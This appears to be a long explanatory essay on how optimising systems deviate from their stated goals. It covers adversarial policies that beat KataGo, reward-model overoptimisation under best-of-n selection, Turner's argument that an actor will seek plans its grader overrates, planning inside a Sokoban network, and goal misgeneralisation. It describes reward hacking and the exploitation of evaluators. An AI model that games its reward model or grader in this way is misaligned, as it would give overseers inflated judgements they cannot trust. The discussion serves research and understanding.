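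The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the attack works. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the adversary captures it. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

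This adversary won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player. *Human games*, another page on the website, shows a novice from the research team beating it convincingly. A Go expert on the team learned its trick by studying its games, then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

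More search reduced KataGo's losses but didn't end them. The search uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to score the positions where it stops. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later experiments by the research organisation FAR AI, compares some of the attacks to the horizon problem in chess. The capture lies so far ahead that the network fails to detect the danger, and the search may then neglect the line that leads to it.

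### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using encirclement positions to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, a new KataGo network using only 32 visits had won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that network, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the second, they trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might judge whether a group is safe by learning a local rule that fails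 on large rings.

The table gives results for attackers trained against each network. The May 2023 figures come from Wang and colleagues, the 27% figure from *Beyond the Board*, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Network | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
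| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers still captured rings. Another attacker found a new position, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse against deeper search.

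The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every attacker it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train this version, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

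Because the transformer also lost, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistake about rings.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000, and loses every game where that happens. This lowers its win rate in ordinary play by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to notice. But an opponent who can create the position in 97% of games will win at least 97% of the time.

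If we know that KataGo plays to win, we can therefore predict its results very well against opponents who play normal Go, including the best professionals, but very badly against an amateur who has learned the trick that beats it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play (beating people or strong programs) from perfect play (choosing an optimal move in every legal position). An exhaustive maximiser with the goal of winning would play perfectly, but KataGo's record against professionals shows only that it is superhuman.

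The attackers needed a lot of training to find KataGo's errors. Training the encirclement adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. But when a system searches for high scores, its own search can find errors in the score without an outside attacker.

### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n selection, a language model generates n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, so their scores estimate how good people would find an answer.

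The system picks the highest-scoring of its n answers, just as an exhaustive maximiser would if its goal were a high score. Anyone who knows the scores can therefore predict its choice with certainty, but the prediction that it will pick the best answer will often be wrong.

Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus an error. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 100 answers:

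1. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The highest score therefore averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5.
3. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The chosen answer's true value averages about 1.8, and its error accounts for the other 1.8.

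Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. When both averages are 0,

expected true value = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, true value would make up a fifth of a high score. The best of 100 would then score about 5.6 and have a true value of about 1.1.

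With equal variances, the averages for different values of n are:

| Answers | Score of the chosen answer | True value of the chosen answer | True value of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. As n grows, the score overestimates the chosen answer's true value by more, but that value also rises, so generating more answers is still worthwhile here.

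A system that knew about the curse could halve every score. This would correct its expectations but leave its choice among the 100 answers unchanged, because halving keeps them in the same order. The correction would change the choice if the system also had an answer with a known value of 2, because the top score among the 100 would fall from 3.5 to 1.8.

### Rare, very large errors

If no score were off by more than e, the chosen answer could be at most 2e worse than the best of the n. Two errors add up here for the same reason as in the loss bounds for route finding. Without a limit on the errors, the result depends on how often very large ones occur.

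Suppose the score is exactly right except for one answer in 1,000, which contains a glitch that adds a random amount in the thousands. Glitches are equally likely in good and bad answers. If any of the n answers has one, the system picks it, and if several do, it picks the one with the largest error almost regardless of quality. The choice is then no better than a random answer. The average true value is the chance of having no glitch times the value of the best answer:

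- 10 answers: 0.99 × 1.54 ≈ 1.5
- 100 answers: 0.90 × 2.51 ≈ 2.3
- 1,000 answers: 0.37 × 3.24 ≈ 1.2
- 10,000 answers: 0.00005 × 3.85 ≈ 0

With 100 answers, this score does better than the one with normal errors. With 10,000, all of the gain has disappeared. Accuracy on typical answers is therefore not enough to judge a score by.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.) They consider an agent that accepts only answers above some score, and raise that threshold without limit. If true value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, the average true value of the accepted answers falls back to the average for all answers. If the error's tail is light enough and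 true value has no upper limit, their average true value grows without limit.

The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high score. If the true value and the error both follow standard normal distributions, a score of 10 is about 72 billion times more likely to come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5 than from a true value of 0 and an error of 10, so a high-scoring answer almost has to be good. With heavy-tailed errors, a high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a good answer with a somewhat smaller error.

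Developers often limit the damage by penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure the change with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Kwa and colleagues show that this safeguard can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average score without limit while keeping its divergence close to zero, by very rarely giving an enormously overrated answer.

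The researchers also examined two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in two of three sets of samples, and the third was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, but the reassuring half of the theorem also requires them to be independent of true value, which the researchers doubt.

### Measurements from 2022 to 2026

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then selected answers using the small models' scores. The large model's score for the selected answers, which they called the gold score, rose at first and later fell.

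For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The expression under the root is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β). If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and the gain disappears at about 200 billion answers. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they fitted R = d × (α − β × log d) instead.

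The gold score fell, which shows that the reward models' errors were not both normal and independent of true value. With errors of that kind, the score would have kept rising, as in the table above.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found the same rise and fall in the share of correct answers to school maths problems. They also proved a limit on what any selection method can guarantee. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers. Suppose we want to do as well as someone who always picks from the best 1% of them. In the worst case, every method falls short by at least

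¼ × √(100 × ε²)

With ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.25 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to at least 1. An average error this small is compatible with an error of 1 on one answer in a hundred. As with KataGo, the error is averaged over ordinary cases, but the search reaches unusual ones.

Huang and colleagues' own method applies pessimism to answers that the model would rarely give, since the reward model's errors may be large for those answers. The method stops pushing the score up after a certain point, so generating more answers doesn't make the result worse. Another approach combines several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which also uses pessimism, cites evidence that combining reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it.

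Khalaf and colleagues look for the best number of answers instead. They argue that as n increases, the average true value either keeps moving in one direction or turns once, and they use a set of answers with known true values to find the turning point. They state their theorem for any bounded true value, which is too general, because the average can turn twice if true value rises, falls and rises again as the score goes up. The result does hold in the case people usually worry about, where true value rises with the score up to some point and falls after it.

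The best n also depends on how much the reward model has learned. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then measured the highest true gain each reward model could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The exact shape is uncertain, because a formula using log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. Under either formula, each further gain requires several times as much data.

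Their theory treats the answers' true values as independent draws from a normal distribution, as in the arithmetic above. It implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who generates more answers without collecting more comparisons will eventually select for errors.

### Turner's argument about evaluators

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 against designing an agent to look for whatever plan an evaluator rates highest. Suppose the designers want diamonds. They build an actor that proposes plans and a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce, and they succeed in making the actor aim for high grades. A plan that makes the grader estimate a trillion diamonds meets this aim, even if it produces none. As the actor becomes more capable, it finds more such plans. The actor doesn't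 have to tamper with anything physical, since the grader can be a formula inside the agent.

Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. One version of the child cares about working hard, and the other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike at first, but then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher. If this child became superintelligent, he could find an argument so persuasive that his mother would give him the highest possible rating for anything. The first child has no reason to look for such an argument.

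On this view, exhaustive comparison is the worst possible design, because it considers every plan that the evaluator would overrate. For example, if the stamp-collecting device's model were imperfect and wrongly predicted that one strange sequence of packets would yield a trillion stamps, the device would find that sequence and send it.

Turner criticizes agents that aim for high evaluations, but he doesn't object to using a grader to reward an agent during training, or to an agent that rates a few plans and takes the best. For example, someone in a bad mood choosing between three research projects may underrate one of them, but is unlikely to make a disastrous choice as a result.

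One reply is that the grader can improve along with the actor, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner answers that this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence. The Go results support him, because a weak player with much less training beat a far stronger one by finding where its judgement failed. But that attacker could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as it needed, and designers can sometimes prevent an actor from doing this. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a model that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the system's goal, such as a tool that inspects the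 system's internal workings.

Turner doubts that a threshold would make the stamp-collecting device safe, because many of the plans above it might still be bad. Kwa and colleagues' theorem covers agents that use such a threshold, and it shows that whether he is right depends on the tail of the error distribution.

Another critic gave the counterexample of a grader that awards 1 point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else. Maximising that grade is harmless. Turner accepted this and narrowed his claim to cases where the agent has to find a good plan that its designers could not have specified themselves.

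More seriously, the first child can be fooled too, because his predictions of which plans will involve hard work contain errors. Turner agrees, but says that this child isn't searching for those errors. I don't think that is enough to protect him. Best-of-n selection isn't designed to fool the reward model, but it still picks overrated answers because it compares so many. A child who truly cared about hard work, but compared a billion plans using a flawed estimate of it, would have the same problem. The first child is protected because he considers few plans and can check a suspicious one before acting on it. He also has a reason to check, whereas the other child would welcome the error.

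Turner argues that comparing every plan wastes computation, because the agent must also defend its own evaluator against everything its search finds. He is replying to readers who object that an AI that doesn't maximise would lose to one that does. The experiments on best-of-n selection partly support his argument, since systems that stopped at the right number of answers did better than ones that continued. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe with almost any goal defined by outcomes. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

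## A Sokoban-playing network: planning that was learned

People wrote the search procedures in A*, Stockfish and KataGo, but a neural network can learn to plan during training without anyone programming a search into it. The best-studied example is a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have traced much of its planning to particular weights, so we can see in some detail what it does instead of comparing every outcome.

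### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes. A box in a corner can never move again, because pushing it out would require standing inside a wall. One wrong push can therefore make a level unsolvable.

The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. Four boxes and a player can be placed on 64 squares in at most about 38 million ways, few enough for A* to find shortest solutions. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) needed between a few seconds and 15 minutes of computing per level for this search. Listing every plan would take far longer, because the median solution has 30 steps and there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences of 30 moves.

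In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network that receives a picture of the level and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. The network has three main layers, runs through them three times before every move, and keeps a memory from one move to the next. The training was "model-free". The network played, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to raise the probability of moves that led to more reward. The researchers didn't give the network the rules, a simulator or a search procedure.

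After a billion steps of play, the network solved 99% of levels it had not trained on. Among rival networks whose structure imitated planning, one that simulated possible futures solved 84%, and one shaped like a search tree solved 57%. The network's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the network. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step. It had 120 steps to finish each level. An exhaustive maximiser with this goal would finish every level that can be finished within 120 steps, using as few steps as possible.

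### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues tested whether the network could use extra computation. They made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept processing the same picture. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler network with a memory did not improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% from six such steps, and the gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. This earned a point immediately but could block the other boxes, so the mistake resembles that of the one-step paperclip machine.

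The network also takes extra time. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps of a level. It loses 0.1 points for each of these steps and ends with the puzzle unchanged.

Several tests suggest that the pacing gives the network time to plan. When the researchers made the network stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the network went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions that could choose to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for walking, and these replaced much of their pacing with standing. A small share of the circles may still be accidental.

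An exhaustive maximiser would never pace, because it finishes all its computation before its first move. But pacing may raise a small network's average score. Suppose a solved level takes 40 steps and earns 14 − 4 = 10 points, while a failed one ends with three boxes in place and earns 3 − 12 = −9. If six steps of pacing raised the chance of success by 4.7 percentage points, they would add 0.047 × 19 ≈ 0.9 points on average and subtract at most 0.6. A bounded-optimal program in Russell and Subramanian's sense could also pace.

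### Reading the plan and changing it

The network's better results with more time might come from some process other than planning, so researchers looked for a plan in its internal activity.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict one fact from a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

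Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes, which correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also found that the plan was worse when the network began pacing in circles. On a scale where 100% means the plan exactly matches the later moves, it averaged 51% at the start of a circle and 68% at comparable moments without pacing. The plan then improved about 60% faster per step during the circles.

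A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so both teams also changed the network's activity to see how its behavior changed. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then altered its activity to represent "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. In the layer where this worked best, the network took the long route in 98.8% of walking cases and 80.6% of pushing cases. Random changes of similar size led it to do so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

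Those levels were simple and made by hand. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could change the direction of a push as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures came from directions that would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate was 82.5%. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

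### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means the network plans to push a box right from there. Similar channels cover the other directions and the player's movements.

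The researchers identified 59 channels that store paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Some path channels store moves up to about ten steps away and others store later moves, so the network can plan for one box to cross a square going right and another to cross it later going down.

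A plan develops as follows:

1. The network raises the numbers next to boxes and next to targets, which creates short pieces of path at both ends.
2. Weights known as plan extension kernels copy a high number from one square to the next. They extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path from running through them.
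4. If a path reaches a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative numbers back along it and erase it, so that another path can grow.
5. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher number wins.
6. Other channels pick out the player's next move from the finished plan.

In one test level, a path growing backwards from a target reached a junction where it could go straight on or turn. It went straight on because the weights for going straight are larger, then turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative numbers spread back from the wall and weakened the path. A new path then formed along the turn at the junction and met the one growing from the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the original path and planned a route straight through the wall.

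After watching plans form, Bush and colleagues had already suspected that the network searches from both ends. This is hard to discover. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI research agents the same question and a trained network, but not the results. The agents recovered an average of 75.8% of the main findings but missed the search from both ends.

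### A race between routes

Unlike an exhaustive maximiser, the Sokoban network doesn't seem to add up the reward for each complete plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search by generating several plans, predicting the value of each and choosing the best. They had looked for a value for each plan in the network's activity but found none, and the extra time it needed didn't match the amount of work A* did on the same levels.

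The 2025 analysis by Taufeeque and colleagues showed that two routes can be active at once, so the network considers alternatives. But it chooses between them by the strength of the numbers in its channels, which don't represent a route's length. The network still tends to take short routes because they are complete sooner. Suppose each end of a path starts as one square and grows by one square per update. A route of 6 pushes is then complete after two updates and a route of 12 after five. By the fifth update, the short route has usually suppressed the long one.

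The researchers tested this with a box that could reach its target by a route of length 7 or one of length 13. When they set the network's memory so that both routes were two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one.

Someone who knew that each step subtracts 0.1 points would predict the short route, and would usually be right. The prediction fails in this test because the network relies on a process that normally favours short routes and has no stored preference for them. The race is therefore a choice-changing shortcut, though it loses few points.

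The network has a more serious limit on larger levels. In 2024, the team replaced its output stage so it could play on larger boards, and it solved some levels three to four times as large as those it had trained on. They then gave it simple zigzag corridors, where the only difficulty is the length of the route. It solved them on boards up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on boards of 16 by 16 or more, no matter how much time it had.

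The numbers in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, and training made the weights strong enough only for small boards. When the researchers multiplied certain weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. Multiplying them by 1.4 could leave it stuck in a loop on a very large board, while the rest of the plan changed chaotically.

Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. Moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changes its plan in a way unrelated to which plan is best. The team found the same main structures in four more networks of this design, but other designs might learn to plan differently.

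### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela's policy network can play strong chess without a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the network looks ahead internally, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version failed. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook.

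The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a slightly altered position, copied the activity for one square into its run on the original position, and measured how much less the network favoured the right move. In the example, copying the activity for the rook's destination had an unusually large effect, although the rook moves there only on the third half-move. Across all puzzles, copying the activity for the third half-move's destination in one of the later layers had an average effect equal to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller for most other squares.

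They also found a component that carries information from the third half-move's destination back to the first one's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could also predict the third half-move with 92% accuracy.

These results show that the network represents and uses its own later moves, but not that it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it considers both. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh half-move, though the signal was weak by then.

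Look-ahead inside a network doesn't always decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles where stopping at an earlier layer would have given the right move but the final output was wrong. On these puzzles too, the network showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found.

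Of these puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They adjusted its activity so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice of move, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously got wrong and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

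Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles the network had failed, an average of 93.1% of the search effort went to the right move, so the training goal wasn't at fault. The network had probably never encountered such positions in training, and applied a habit that works well in ordinary games. Knowing that its goal is to win and that it can find the winning line is therefore not enough to predict its move.

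### Foraging agents

Sokoban and chess players can see the whole board. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares, where an agent sees only a 9-by-11 area at a time. The agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The layout changes every episode.

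The agents had memory but no explicit model of the world. They first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had eaten less and avoided those where they had met more predators. Agents without memory did much worse.

This behaviour suggests planning less strongly than the Sokoban interventions do, because an agent that had learned the rule "when hungry, go back to a safe place with food left" would behave in much the same way without predicting the results of different trips. Researchers could distinguish planning from such a rule by blocking the usual path to a remembered place and checking whether the agent takes the added length of the detour into account before it sets out.

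### Whether training does the evaluating

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* (2023) that the comparison of outcomes happens mostly outside the finished system. Real agents don't have the resources for that comparison, but a selection process such as evolution or training can still favour whatever serves a goal by trying many variants and keeping those that do well. The resulting systems don't have to repeat the comparison and can rely on heuristics that worked, along with some search on tasks where search helps.

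Much of the evidence from Sokoban fits this view. In two billion steps of training, the network made at least 16 million attempts at levels, and the rewards shaped its weights. Once trained, it receives only a picture of the board and no reward. The penalty for each step influenced training, but it appears in the finished network only indirectly, through a competition between routes that short ones tend to win. The search is also specific to the task, since a channel that means "push a box right from here" is no use for any other problem.

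The obvious reply is that stored heuristics fail in new situations, so training on varied situations should favour systems that work out consequences for themselves. Guez and colleagues chose randomly generated puzzles for this reason, since no network could memorise the right move for every layout. Their network learned a method that works on new levels, and later studies showed that the method involves plans. Leela also supports the reply. Its network's heuristics fail on unusual sacrifices, but its usual search, given enough time, finds the moves the network missed.

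Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. This fits most of DragonGod's view, which allows for search on particular tasks. The two sides disagree more about how general such search becomes. In Sokoban, the search carried over to new layouts and to three extra boxes, but failed in a plain corridor longer than anything in training. Knowing the network's goal is therefore enough to predict that it will solve almost any new level of the usual size, but not that it will solve an easy level on a bigger board.

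## A language-model agent in grid mazes, compared with the shortest path

The Sokoban network learned its puzzle from rewards over millions of attempts. A language-model agent usually gets its goal in words, often for a task it never practised, and writes out some reasoning before it acts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely one such agent follows its stated goal in mazes, where a computer can work out the best moves from every square.

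The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI that anyone can download. Before each move, it received the whole maze as a grid of text symbols, with A for its own position, G for the goal and # for a wall. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It reasoned briefly, then moved one square up, down, left or right.

An exhaustive maximiser with this goal always moves along a shortest path. The researchers found the shortest paths with A* and counted how many of the agent's moves followed one. Their mazes had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side and six wall densities, from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze with no loops). They made ten random mazes for each of the 30 combinations and ran the agent ten times on each, for 3,000 runs.

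| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

Accuracy also fell as the mazes got larger, from 97.3% in the smallest to 78.7% in the largest. It fell steadily as distance from the goal increased, up to about 20 steps. Beyond that, the results were noisy.

Part of the effect of walls is that they reduce the number of optimal moves. In an open room with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are optimal, so a random guess is right half the time. In a maze with no loops, only one move is optimal, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The fall with size needs another explanation, because every size had the same mix of wall densities.

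A modest error rate can stop the agent from reaching the goal. The researchers ended a run after 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path, so if that path has 20 steps, the agent gets 30. If all its mistakes are steps backwards, it can make at most five, since 25 steps forward and 5 back leave it exactly at the goal. It therefore has to be right on at least 83% of its moves. Someone who knows the agent's goal can safely predict that it will cross an open room, but not that it will get through a large maze full of walls.

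Arghal and colleagues also reflected the mazes, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes alter which moves are correct but not the difficulty. Across 300 pairs of mazes for each change, they found no significant difference in any of their measures, and the effects on success and accuracy were small. The agent therefore has no strong tendency to favor one direction, such as right.

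### A useless key

The agent does seem to have a habit involving keys. The researchers built three more kinds of maze. In the first, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, and the agent has to fetch a key. In the second, they removed the door but left the key. In the third, two routes to the goal are equally short, and a useless key lies on one of them. They compared the third kind with the same maze without the key. They ran the agent about 100 times in each kind of maze.

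| | Key and door | Key, no door | Two routes, key on one | Two routes, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs that collected the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

The agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time it needed the key, so it can pursue an instrumental goal. In runs without the door, it still collected the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

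Random errors are unlikely to explain why GPT-OSS-20B collected the key in about one run in six. If the key lies two squares off the shortest route, an agent that makes random mistakes on 2.8% of its moves would make two in a row at that point about once in 1,300 runs, and some of those would lead away from the key. GPT-OSS-20B also chose each move anew from the current maze, so a long detour required the same kind of mistake several times. A habit of going to keys easily explains this repetition, because the key is still there at the next step.

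The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Arghal and colleagues don't report how many wrong moves would go towards the key by chance. In a narrow maze, that could be half of them or more. Replacing the key with a meaningless letter would provide that comparison.

It's also unclear where the habit comes from. The researchers suspect the model's training, since picking up a key usually means progress in a game. But the instructions for these mazes stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, and the agent may have been following that advice where it no longer applied. Running the second maze without the passage about keys would help separate the two explanations.

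Both routes in the two-route maze are optimal, so an agent that goes past the key is still acting optimally. The key may act as a tie-breaker, like the rules that decide between equal routes in A*. An agent with no preference would pass the key in about half its runs, and GPT-OSS-20B did so in two-thirds. But the researchers don't report how often it took that route without the key, so it may have preferred the route anyway. They conclude that the key lowered the success rate, but the difference is only about four runs in 100, which could easily be chance. The squares visited with and without the key overlapped by an average of 65.6%, but the agent's runs can also differ when the maze stays the same.

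### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had found a stronger attraction to keys in agents trained by reward. Their agents moved around mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn reward. The researchers trained the agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

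The agents routinely detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen, with chests still unopened.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds this test, shows why training didn't correct the habit. Most of its mazes have either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. With 3 keys, every key can open a chest, so an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but still opens chests. With 10 keys, seven are useless, and the same agent makes long detours for them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may also learn to seek keys more easily, because keys give more frequent signs of progress than chests do.

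Once no chests are left to open, a key has as little value as the car keys in the chocolate example, but the trained agents kept collecting keys.

More varied training can prevent this kind of error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that gather apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games collected too many shields when it played for 200 steps. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included periods with no monsters left, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the rewarded coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agents learned to run right and mostly ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

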